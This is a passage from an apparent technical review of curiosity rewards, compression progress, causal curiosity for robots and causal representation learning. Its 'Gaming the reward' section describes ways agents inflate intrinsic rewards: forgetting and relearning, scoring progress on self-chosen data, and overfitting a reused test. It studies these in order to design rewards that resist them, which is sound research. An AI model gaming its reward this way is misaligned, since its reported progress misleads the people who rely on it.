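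Houthooft and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments. They explain that the two are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly. If a probability moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the gain is about 0.0003 bits under either version. VIME usually computes its bonus from one small step of the network's weights, so these experiments were unlikely to reveal a difference.

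### Where the two criteria part

Larger differences appear when the description includes the cost of the model and when the agent can't update its beliefs perfectly.

Information gain rewards a fact the first time the agent learns it, whereas compression progress rewards a regularity only once the agent has enough data that stating the regularity shortens the total description. A person can learn all they need to know from a single test of the pill, but that test yields no compression progress. Watching apples fall does yield progress, because one law describes every fall. Compression progress is therefore a better guide to laws like gravity than to isolated facts, however important. It also doesn't distinguish between laws and trivial repetition, as the plate example shows.

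An ideal Bayesian reasoner gains information only from new observations. A real agent may not yet have found the best description of its old observations, so it can also make compression progress by thinking about them. Schmidhuber counts this as one of two ways to earn the reward; the other is to take actions that produce new data. An agent with a large backlog of badly compressed data might therefore do best to stop experimenting for a while.

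Calculating the reward exactly takes a lot of computation, and more as time goes on, because the agent has to run both compressors over its whole history. Schmidhuber (2015) suggests measuring improvement on only the most recent trial, while retraining the world model on randomly chosen earlier trials so that it doesn't forget them. Rewards can also arrive long after the actions that led to them, because the compressor may take many steps to improve. The agent then has to work out which actions produced the reward.

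### Predicting progress before making it

An agent learns how much progress an experiment yields only after running it and training on the result, so to choose well it needs to forecast that progress. It could train a second model to do this, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, list several obstacles. The quantity to predict keeps changing as the agent learns. Each training example for the second model may require a full round of learning. And when a model improves after training on a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items were responsible.

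Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask instead whether past progress on an object helps predict future progress. Their main tool is the complexity-runtime profile, which gives the length of the shortest program that prints a string within r steps, for every r. For example, a program with very little time can hardly do more than quote the first million binary digits of pi, which takes about a million bits. With enough time, a short program can calculate them. The profile therefore starts at about a million bits and later drops steeply, and each such drop is a breakthrough. To assess whether a new object is interesting to a particular agent, they append the object to the agent's compressed past and study the profile of the whole string. A drop can then come from structure in the object or from a connection between the object and what the agent already knows.

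Their theorems use a related curve that measures search effort by the size of the model, in bits, instead of by runtime. Suppose the last breakthrough came with a model of m bits and the agent has since searched all models smaller than t bits without another. The chance of any further breakthrough is then roughly

2^−(t − m),

provided that there is still plenty of room for compression. The expected future progress falls at the same rate. Ten bits of stagnation reduce the chance by a factor of about 1,000, and 20 bits by a factor of a million. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter in this analysis. Practical methods, by contrast, often rely on the size of the latest improvement.

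The formula is only accurate up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, this factor could offset some unspecified multiple of 20 bits of stagnation, so the formula is of little use for short gaps. To convert model size into runtime, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any computable function, so one more bit of stagnation can correspond to an impossibly long wait.

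#### The effect of the prior

These forecasts depend on which strings the agent expects to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors:

- The length prior corresponds to typing the string itself at random, so it favours short strings.
- The algorithmic prior corresponds to typing a program at random and running it, so it favours strings with short programs.
- The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

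The chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the length of stagnation under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, but it is higher under the algorithmic prior. Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits and the agent has searched models up to 900 bits. Another breakthrough would then be expected to save about 2 bits under the length prior and 50 under the algorithmic prior. It is also about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, expected progress is close to zero however long the stagnation, because a string that needs an enormous runtime to compress is extremely improbable in the first place.

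#### Tests on small computers

Because nobody can run programs for Busy Beaver times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each:

| System | How it computes | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly rewrites a string according to fixed rules | About 120 million |
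| Rule 110 | Updates a row of black and white cells from their neighbours | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with very few instructions | About 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs, so each of those outputs had a profile of program lengths and runtimes. The researchers then measured how much further compression remained as a function of the number of steps since the last improvement. In all three systems, the remaining compression shrank towards zero as that number grew. It was generally highest under the algorithmic prior, as the theory predicts. Under the speed prior, more compression remained than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where programs need some time before they produce anything complex.

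These results support the simple rule that an agent should work on whatever has improved most recently, all else being equal. But the tests used tiny programs and no learning agent, and the researchers weighted the outputs by the same priors that the theory assumes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the rule to be too simple for subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles and a long record of progress should count for more.

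Like greedy information gain, the rule gives an agent no reason to open a drawer that hides the plate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer a similar objection by arguing that knowledge about an object's content amounts to a better prior. That is reasonable, but it means the agent must learn a good deal about its world before it can forecast progress well.

### Gaming the reward

An agent may find ways to earn compression progress without learning anything useful. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, study when this can happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Their remedy is to measure progress on a fixed test set that the agent can't see, choose or change. Let E(t) be the model's average loss on the test after step t, where the loss is the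 number of bits or similar units needed to encode the right answers. The reward is

r(t) = E(t − 1) − E(t),

which is negative whenever the model gets worse.

This reward is hard to game because every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the sum of the rewards, so the total is just E(0) − E(T). If the loss goes from 5 to 4, back up to 4.5 and then down to 3, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the net drop in loss. The agent therefore can't earn more by taking extra steps to reach the same final loss. It also can't earn reward from noise indefinitely, because the loss on random data can never fall below the entropy of the data.

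A real test set is a finite sample, so the measured loss may differ from the true loss. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the agent runs, because the total depends only on the first and last measurements. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test items and losses between 0 and 4.6, a standard bound limits this excess to 0.94 with 95% confidence. The bound is useless for a large neural network that could memorise the test set.

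Mittal and Gupta then show what goes wrong without each condition.

An agent that is rewarded for improving but not penalized for getting worse can earn reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same thing. In one experiment, a model that did this ended slightly worse than it began, with a true change of −0.07, but collected a reward of 1.42. By the same argument, rewarding the absolute size of a change would also reward the forgetting itself. One of Schmidhuber's two 1991 systems used the absolute value of the predicted change as its reward.

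If the agent measures progress on data it chose itself, its rewards do not add up to the reduction in any fixed loss. It can improve on easy material while getting worse at everything else. In the experiment, this measure of progress was between 29 and 30, while progress on the hidden test was between 0.72 and 0.74, so measuring progress on the agent's own data overstated its improvement about 40-fold.

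Reusing a test too often can let an attacker overfit to it without ever seeing the items. An attacker received 8,000 scores on a 200-item test, and its reward exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice the permitted excess of 1.64, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or using a fresh sample of items each time kept the excess within the limit.

The second failure bears directly on Schmidhuber's original reward, because an agent helps choose all the data in its history. Testing both compressors on the whole history offers some protection. If the agent forgets something it once knew, its description of the old data gets longer and it loses reward. The shortcut of scoring only the latest trial removes that protection, so the agent depends on retraining to keep it from forgetting. Even testing on the whole history can't stop an agent from filling that history with plates.

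### Does the safer reward help an agent learn?

Mittal and Gupta also tested whether their reward leads to better choices. A model learned to solve puzzles that require transforming one colored grid into another. At each step, a scheduling algorithm chose one of 32 sources of training data, of which 24 produced learnable puzzles and 8 random noise. They changed only the reward between versions, and trained each version 20 times for 5,000 steps.

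The alternatives included prediction error and two novelty rewards. Random network distillation rewards an agent for inputs where it can't yet predict a fixed random network's output. The intrinsic curiosity module rewards errors in predicting features that the agent has learned by inferring its own actions. Two other versions used no reward, with one sampling the sources at random and the other sampling them in turn. An oracle sampled only from the learnable sources.

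| Reward | Accuracy | Test loss | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 ± 0.006 | 1.748 ± 0.013 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 ± 0.026 | 1.845 ± 0.053 | 50.4% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 ± 0.004 | 1.751 ± 0.012 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 1.808 ± 0.027 | 17.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 ± 0.005 | 1.773 ± 0.013 | 25.0% |
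| Each source in turn | 0.371 ± 0.006 | 1.778 ± 0.012 | 25.0% |
| Oracle | 0.391 ± 0.005 | 1.728 ± 0.012 | 0% |

Progress on the hidden test gave the best accuracy apart from the oracle. It clearly beat prediction error, which led the model to spend half its training on noise, but it only narrowly beat uniform sampling, by 0.387 to 0.376. The margin was small partly because even the oracle scored only 0.391.

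Mittal and Gupta acknowledge the narrow margin and put more weight on how little training went to noise under their reward. That evidence is also mixed, because the share was 21.9%, not far below the 25% expected from choosing at random. The intrinsic curiosity module trained even less on noise but finished well below uniform sampling, so avoiding noise evidently doesn't ensure a good choice among the learnable sources. A harder problem with many more useless sources would better test whether the reward is worth using.

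Somebody also has to collect the hidden test before the agent starts exploring, which is difficult when little is known about the environment. Whoever picks the test decides which regularities earn reward, just as whoever picks the target decides what counts as information gain. Mittal and Gupta say their guarantee doesn't show that the test covers everything its users care about.

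## Causal curiosity: experiments whose outcomes have few causes

Information gain and compression progress both measure how much an agent learns, and neither gives it a reason to learn about one cause at a time. For example, pushing a block can earn as much reward as two experiments that reveal its mass and roughness separately. Sontakke and colleagues designed an intrinsic reward, called causal curiosity, to get agents to tell such causes apart. It favours experiments whose outcomes have short descriptions, on the theory that such outcomes have few causes.

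### The argument from independent mechanisms

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, supplied the theory. They wanted to infer causal links between individual objects, such as two texts or two genomes, without statistical samples. They measure what two strings have in common by their algorithmic mutual information,

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

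where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings. Suppose two people write down the same 1,000 bits. If the bits are random, each string has a complexity of about 1,000 and so does the pair, so the strings share about 1,000 bits. Presumably one person copied the other, or both copied a third source. But if the bits are the binary digits of π, a short program prints them. The strings then share little information, and the match may be a coincidence.

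The algorithmic Markov condition extends this idea to any number of objects. It states that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, nothing except the object's own effects can help to describe it more briefly. Equivalently, up to a constant,

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ).

The shortest description of all the objects together therefore explains how each one arises from its direct causes.

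Janzing and Schölkopf prove the condition for a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and one extra input, and the extra inputs share no information. They also assume that the mechanisms, the rules that turn causes into effects, are independent of each other. Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, give the example of a solar cell. Moving it into the shade changes how much light it receives but not how it turns light into power, while using a more efficient cell changes how light is turned into power but not how much light arrives. Janzing and Schölkopf call this independence a first principle because deriving it from the Markov condition would be circular.

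Sontakke and colleagues build on it as follows:

1. The causal factors of an environment act through independent mechanisms.
2. Information from independent mechanisms does not cancel, so the information in an outcome is the sum of what its causes put into it.
3. An outcome with more causes therefore contains more information and needs a longer description.
4. An agent that looks for outcomes with short descriptions will therefore find outcomes with few causes, and ideally with only one.

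They present the middle steps as intuition, not a theorem. A follow-up paper, *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021), states the third step more strongly, with the description length of an outcome proportional to the number of its causes.

The agent is supposed to choose the actions that minimise the MDL total L(M) + L(O|M), where O is the set of outcomes and M is a model that sorts them into two clusters. The model is the same for every experiment, so L(M) is constant and the agent's reward is −L(O|M).

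### Four blocks

Suppose an agent has four blocks. Two weigh 1 kg and two weigh 4 kg, and each pair has one smooth block (friction coefficient 0.4) and one rough block (0.8). The agent can push a block sideways or pull it upwards with 30 newtons for a fifth of a second. The table shows how far each block moves in that time, in centimetres.

| Experiment | Light, smooth | Light, rough | Heavy, smooth | Heavy, rough | Bits per outcome | Causes |
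|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 52 | 44 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Mass and roughness |
| Lift | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Mass |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Here the number of bits rises with the number of causes, as the argument predicts. An agent that maximises information gain about which block it has would push, because a single push identifies the block. Lifting gives only half as much information, but the result is easier to interpret, because blocks that rise are light and blocks that stay are heavy. The agent can find this grouping without knowing any physics, whereas with the four distances it would still have to work out that 52 and 44 belong together.

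An agent that minimised the objective Sontakke and colleagues state would sit still, like the agent in the dark room, because doing nothing has the shortest description.

Their robot did move, because the reward that they implemented differs from the stated one. It is

(smallest distance between outcomes in different clusters) − (largest distance within cluster 1) − (largest distance within cluster 2).

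They compare whole paths, using a measure that allows for differences in timing, but the final distances are enough for this example. The push scores 37 − 8 − 7 = 22, the lift scores 40 − 0 − 0 = 40, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore lifts, as its designers intended.

The two subtracted terms fit the MDL account because tight clusters take few bits to describe. The first term doesn't fit, because moving two clusters further apart doesn't shorten the description of the outcomes once the clusters no longer overlap. This separation term additionally requires different blocks to behave differently, and without it the agent would have no reason to act.

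### Short descriptions with many causes

The argument also needs a short description to imply few causes, and this can fail in several ways.

Causes can carry different amounts of information. A mass with eight equally likely values carries 3 bits, while shape and roughness together carry 2 bits if each has two values. An agent that minimised bits would therefore prefer an experiment that revealed both shape and roughness to one that revealed the exact mass, even though the mass experiment has only one cause. The two-cluster model partly avoids this by treating every factor as having a low and a high value. But the factors still vary within a cluster, and that variation counts against the experiment.

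An outcome can also carry less information than its causes. Suppose the agent pushes each of the four blocks gently, with 6 newtons. Only the light, smooth block moves, so the outcome carries 0.81 bits, fewer than the lift, even though it depends on both mass and roughness. The implemented reward may not correct this. Suppose the push lasts a full second and the arm can't raise anything higher than 40 centimetres. The block slides 100 centimetres, so the push scores 100 while the lift still scores 40, and the agent chooses the push. It then sorts the blocks into "light and smooth" and "everything else", a grouping that isolates neither mass nor roughness.

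The algorithmic Markov condition doesn't rule this out, because its sum covers the causes and the outcome together. For the blocks,

K(mass, roughness, outcome) = K(mass) + K(roughness) + K(outcome | mass, roughness),

and this puts no lower limit on the complexity of the outcome alone. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, use the condition in a way that respects this. They score an observation as anomalous if it has a much shorter description than its probability would suggest, as when every sensor in a system returns the same reading. They then prove that the score of a cause and its effect together is the score of the cause plus the score of the effect given the cause, which makes it possible to trace an anomaly to the mechanism that failed. Their sum works because it includes the causes, but Sontakke and colleagues' agent can't observe those.

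Causes may also be correlated in the blocks the agent happens to have. If every heavy block is rough and every light one is smooth, a push has two possible outcomes and carries 1 bit, the same as a lift.

Simple observations can hide a complicated causal structure. Suppose one of eight lamps switches on and off at random, and each of the others copies one other lamp, without loops. An observer always sees all eight on or all eight off, whatever the wiring. But there are 8⁷ possible wirings, about two million, so specifying which lamps would follow if somebody switched each one by hand takes 21 bits. An agent that preferred the simplest outcomes would only watch these lamps and never switch one itself. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves that in some families of causal models, the observations have a description of constant length, while the answers to questions about interventions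 need more bits.

### The robot experiments

Sontakke and colleagues tested causal curiosity on a simulated robot with three fingers and one block to handle. The method works as follows:

1. A planner proposes 30 experiments, each a sequence of six control signals for the robot's joints.
2. The robot runs every experiment on every block in the training set, and the simulator resets the scene each time.
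3. The agent sorts the blocks' paths into two clusters and calculates the reward.
4. The planner keeps the best 10% of the experiments and proposes new ones like them, for ten rounds in all.
5. The best experiment gives each block a label, 0 or 1. The agent divides the blocks by label and repeats the whole procedure within each group.

In the last step, the agent picks out blocks it believes have similar masses and then looks for another difference among them. This serves as a substitute for holding mass constant.

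| Training set | Environments | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 5 | Mass, from 0.1 to 0.5 kg |
| SizeMass | 30 | Mass, and size from 5 to 10 cm |
| ShapeSizeMass | 60 | Mass, size, and shape (cube or sphere) |

In each case, the agent found experiments that sorted the blocks by one factor at a time. To sort by mass, it learned to grasp and lift a block, and in some runs it used the enclosure wall for support. To tell cubes from spheres, it learned a gentle sideways push that made the spheres roll. The researchers also tried the reward on four simulated bodies usually trained to walk or run, with body masses from half to one and a half times the usual value. Without being given a task, a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to do a front flip, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop.

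These behaviours were useful starting points for tasks. A conventional planner needed about 2.5 times as much data to learn similar skills from a task reward as the agent needed to learn these behaviours. When Sontakke and colleagues then had the agent lift a block to a set height, it started well and eventually matched the conventional planner.

Another experiment tested whether the labels helped the agent handle unfamiliar blocks. An agent learned to move and turn blocks of 0.1 to 0.5 kg, with each block's label as an extra input, and then had to do the same with blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. It did much better than an agent trained on the same blocks without labels, and the advantage grew when size varied as well. This is good evidence that knowing a block's approximate mass helps, but weaker evidence for causal curiosity, because neither of the two comparison agents got a mass label from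 another source, such as a fixed test lift.

Giving the agent both rewards at once made it worse at the task. The causal curiosity reward is highest when some blocks rise and others stay on the table, but the task reward is for lifting all of them, so the agent did better when it experimented first and learned the task afterwards. The result depends on this form of curiosity. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) also adds a curiosity reward to a task reward, with an adjustable weight. Its curiosity reward is for visiting states where a causal model predicts worse than a model that allows every variable to affect every other, so the agent can earn it without leaving half its blocks on the table.

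### What the designers supplied

Causal curiosity uses no task reward or labels, but the designers still made several decisions that shaped what the agent could find.

"Causal Curiosity" varied only the mass, size and shape of the blocks, although the simulator has many other factors, including gravity and several friction coefficients. The agent therefore never had to work out whether a block was hard to push because it was heavy or because the floor was rough, even though that problem motivated the work. When friction is the same everywhere, pushing a block can reveal its mass as well as lifting it can.

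They also set the number of factors by fixing how many splits the procedure makes, and they decided that each split should produce two groups. The agent received the block's position and orientation directly, so it didn't have to find the object in an image. It could also repeat an experiment from the same starting point on every block, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with real objects. Some help of this kind is unavoidable, and Sontakke and colleagues cite a proof that no method can separate the factors behind raw data without built-in assumptions.

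One of the paper's tests shows how much the choice of input matters. The agent learned to test mass by pushing along x when it received only the block's horizontal coordinate x, and by lifting when it received only the height z. The blocks and the reward were the same, so the difference in input led to the different experiments. In the four-block example, an agent that sees only horizontal movement can't distinguish lifting from doing nothing, so it would have to push, and friction would affect its results.

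The number of experiments also grows exponentially with the number of factors. Each level of splitting doubles the number of groups, and every group needs its own experiment, so three factors take 7 experiments, ten take 1,023 and twenty take about a million. Every experiment needs at least two blocks to compare, so the number of training environments must grow at the same rate.

Sontakke and colleagues concede that their method scales exponentially. They reply that a human experimenter would face the same difficulty, and that varying one factor at a time remains the standard way to do science. That fairly describes common practice, but statisticians have long had more efficient designs for people who can set the factors themselves. Suppose three factors have two values each and their effects add up. Eight trials, one for each combination, let an experimenter compare four trials with four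 others for every factor. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 trials for the same precision, with four at the starting values and four for each change. An agent that can't set a block's mass has fewer options, but it could still analyse several factors together instead of repeatedly dividing its blocks.

### Later tests and uses

*GalilAI* used the same reward to detect that something in the environment had changed. Suppose a robot that has trained on blocks of various masses fails to lift a new one. The block may be heavy, or one of the robot's motors may be broken. The agent takes the training environments that most resemble the new one, here those with heavy blocks, and searches for an experiment that splits them and the new environment into two clusters. If the new environment ends up in a cluster by itself, the agent concludes that something that was constant during training has changed,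 and it could then hand control to a person. Sontakke and colleagues report that this worked much better than comparing the predictions of neural networks trained on the old and new environments. The method suits this problem well because the agent only has to detect the change, not identify its cause.

Arana-Catania and Guo (2025), in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, tested how accurately the original method identifies factors. They used the same simulator with 20 environments at a time and varied mass, size, gravity, lateral friction (which resists sliding) and spinning friction (which resists turning on the spot). They scored the agent's labels with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 for perfect labels and about 0.5 for guesses between two equal groups.

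When one factor varied, the agent labelled every environment correctly, even after the researchers had narrowed the ranges by a factor of about 700. In one case it distinguished friction coefficients of 0.0012 and 0.0021. Narrowing the gap between the low and high groups to about 4% of their width caused a few mistakes and reduced the separation of the clusters by about a quarter.

The method performed worse when another factor varied at random. The table gives some results for the original planner and for a neural network that learned to choose the actions.

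| Factor to identify | Factor that also varied | F1, original planner | F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Lateral friction | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | Mass | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Size | Any of the others | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spinning friction | Size | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The top two rows resemble the problem of the heavy block and the rough floor. The agent identified mass almost perfectly while friction varied, but it identified friction less reliably while mass varied. We would expect this if lifting removes the effect of friction and no equally simple action removes the effect of mass.

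Arana-Catania and Guo also added the F1 score to the reward, with ten times the weight of cluster separation, so their agent, unlike the original, learned from the true labels. Even so, its labels for spinning friction were little better than guesses when size varied. The clusters in that experiment were fairly distinct, with a separation score of 0.70 to 0.77 out of 1, so they probably reflected size instead. An agent rewarded only for separation would have had no sign of this error.

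Arana-Catania and Guo call this a "hard limit" of the method. That may be too pessimistic, because they required the agent to identify a particular factor while another varied, whereas the original agent can start with whichever factor is easiest to identify and then look for the next among blocks with the same value of the first. It might find size first and spinning friction afterwards. Arana-Catania and Guo also write that the original experiments held all other factors constant, but Sontakke and colleagues describe training sets in which up to three factors varied at once. Still, the recursive procedure depends on the first split being clean, and it might not be if the easiest split were something like "light and smooth".

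Another approach is to tell the robot which properties to measure. *PhysCaP* (2026) gives a robot separate modules that estimate mass and stiffness from how an object responds to the gripper, and the robot uses the results to plan its task. The modules need no training. *PhysCaP* includes them because models that estimate such properties from images alone proved unreliable. This approach avoids meaningless clusters, but the robot can measure only the properties its designers thought of, so it doesn't try to discover properties itself, as causal curiosity was meant to do.

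### Inferring causal direction from existing data

Other researchers have used Janzing and Schölkopf's theory more directly, to decide which of two correlated variables is the cause and which the effect. Their methods also minimise description length, but they compare two models of the same existing data, whereas causal curiosity keeps the model fixed and compares the data that different actions would produce. Because these methods don't choose which data to collect, they can't shorten the description by choosing an empty record, so they need no separation term.

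The algorithmic Markov condition alone can't settle the direction. As Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain, describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a constant, provided that each description starts from the shortest program for the first string. A further postulate breaks the tie. It states that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect share no information. If X causes Y, it follows that

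K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)),

again up to a constant.

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate this with a variable X that is −1 or +1 with equal probability and a variable Y that is a bell curve whose centre shifts with X. Describing X first takes no parameters for X and three for Y: the midpoint, the size of the shift and the width of the curve. Describing Y first takes the same three parameters for its distribution, which has two humps, and two more for the S-shaped curve that gives the probability of X for each Y. If each parameter takes 10 bits, the totals are 30 bits and 50 bits. The extra 20 bits are redundant, because one can calculate the S-curve's parameters from the other three. If Y were the cause, it would be a strange coincidence for the S-curve to match the two humps exactly.

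In practice, researchers use MDL, which also counts the bits for the data. Marx and Vreeken prove that this is legitimate on average, because the data add the same expected number of bits in both directions. On 95 real pairs of variables with known causes, Budhathoki and Vreeken inferred the right direction for 67%, and for all 21 pairs to which their method gave the highest confidence.

More recent methods do better, though the theory may not explain why. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) split the scores of four leading methods into a part for the cause and a part for the mechanism. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the complete methods scored 68.1 to 80.5, but the part for the cause alone scored only 49.0 to 55.6. They attribute this to crude assumptions, such as treating the cause as uniformly distributed, which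 mean that the decision depends almost entirely on the part for the mechanism. They propose a better estimate of the cause's description length, and their method performs about as well as the best of the others.

All of these methods assume that no hidden third variable affects both of the observed ones. They are mainly useful when experiments are impossible or unethical. To find out whether light drives a solar cell's output or the reverse, an agent that can act can simply cover the cell and see whether the power drops.

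## Whether different agents would find the same variables

Sontakke and colleagues' robot tested mass by pushing when it saw one coordinate and by lifting when it saw another. Two agents exploring the same world could likewise end up with different variables, even if both predict their observations perfectly. Whether enough data would lead them to the same variables depends on identifiability. A model is identifiable if no two settings of its unknowns give the same distribution of data, so unlimited data would single out the right one. If two settings give the same distribution, more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

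For learned variables, researchers settle for slightly less. No data can tell an agent which variable to list first, or whether to record temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) therefore treats the true variables Z* as identified if the learned variables Z satisfy

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)),

where π reorders the variables and each ψ_j is a reversible change of scale. A weaker version recovers only groups of variables. An agent might then have two numbers that together encode mass and friction, with neither number corresponding to mass alone.

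### Rotated factors

Let A and B be independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only their scaled sum and difference:

U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2.

U and V are then also independent and standard normal. The agent could take A and B as the factors, or U and V, or any other rotation of the axes, and every choice gives the same probability to every record. MDL doesn't find the true pair either. The data take the same number of bits to encode under each choice, so MDL picks the factors that take the fewest bits to state, which are U and V because they need no formula.

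An experiment can settle the matter. If something holds A at 1 while B varies, U + V equals √2 on every trial, so V falls by exactly as much as U rises. U and V, which were unrelated before, now have a correlation of −1. If the agent assumes that the experiment fixed a single factor, it can conclude that this factor is proportional to U + V. Holding B fixed instead gives a correlation of +1, and the same assumption lets the agent conclude that the fixed factor is proportional to U − V.

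Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not only for bell curves. Such factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, even though changing any old factor changes all the new ones. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back. Raising one old factor from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.5 then moves both new factors from 0.5 to 0.82. A method that uses only the observations can't determine which set of factors produced them.

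The theorem still allows a method to succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To find out how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. The models were trained on fixed collections of images, so training did not include experiments in which one factor was held constant to see what changed.

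### What interventions add

In interventional causal representation learning, a learner receives several datasets from one system, each collected under a different intervention on the system's hidden factors. The learner observes only a mixture of these factors, such as pixels, and usually isn't told which factor each intervention changed.

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, show why such data help. Suppose two sets of data come from two different interventions on the same factor, and each intervention is perfect, meaning that it cuts the factor off from its usual causes. Everything else about the system is the same in both sets, including the way it turns factors into pixels. In the ratio of the two probabilities of an image x, all of that cancels:

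p₁(x)/p₂(x) = q₁(v)/q₂(v),

where v is the factor's value in that image and q₁ and q₂ are its distributions under the two interventions. If these are bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, the natural logarithm of the ratio is ½ − v. A learner that can estimate the ratio can therefore read v off the image without knowing how the camera works.

With one such pair of interventions for every factor, von Kügelgen and colleagues recover all the factors and the causal graph, which shows which factors directly affect which others. With two factors, one intervention on each is enough if the learner also has data from the undisturbed system and the mechanisms don't match by coincidence. They also prove that interventional data can at best recover the factors up to order and scale. Their proofs assume that the learner knows the number of factors, that the mixture is smooth and reversible,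 and that each intervention changes only one factor. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops another of their assumptions, that the learner knows which interventions form a pair.

A factor that no experiment intervenes on can stay ambiguous even in very simple systems. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two hidden factors, where Z₁ is −Z₂ plus noise and an experiment changes how much Z₂ varies. A second model, which replaces Z₁ with the sum Z₁ + Z₂, fits the data equally well before and after the experiment. Its causal graph is different, because Z₁ + Z₂ is just the noise and doesn't depend on Z₂. An intervention that replaces Z₁ with fresh noise would tell the models apart. It removes the link between Z₁ and Z₂ but makes Z₁ + Z₂ depend on Z₂, and a perfect intervention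 on a factor can't create a new dependence in the correct model.

Two recent results relax the requirement of one clean intervention per factor. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow interventions that alter several factors at once and weaken the influence of those factors' causes without removing it, as often happens in genetics. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduce the number of experiments required.

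| Result | Mixture | Interventions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear, with linear causal relations | One perfect intervention per factor | Factors and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, reversible mixture | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Factors and graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth, reversible mixture, with restrictions on the noise | Many varied ones, on any number of unknown factors | Graph, and factors that may still be mixed with some of their causes |
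| Lee and colleagues | Linear, with linear causal relations | A number that grows with the logarithm of the number of factors | Factors and graph |

Ng and colleagues gain flexibility, but their conditions require eight different environments when there are only two factors and one affects the other, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues need three sets of data. The affected factor may also stay mixed with its cause. If a burner heats a pan, for instance, the learned "pan temperature" could be some combination of the pan's temperature and the burner setting.

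Lee and colleagues use fewer experiments by intervening on many factors at a time. For any two factors, some experiment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. There are 20 ways to choose three of six experiments, so six experiments are enough for 20 factors if each factor is changed in a different set of three. Twelve are enough for 924. The learner works out afterwards which factors each experiment changed. It also needs data at two noise levels, and the noise in each factor must change by a different ratio between them.

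These theorems help an exploring agent only if its actions happen to change the hidden factors separately. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) concedes that anyone who can intervene on every hidden factor already has partial knowledge of them. A robot starts with motor commands, and it can't check whether they change the factors separately until it knows what the factors are.

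### Which actions count as interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a further difficulty through an imagined conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A moves to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. He eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

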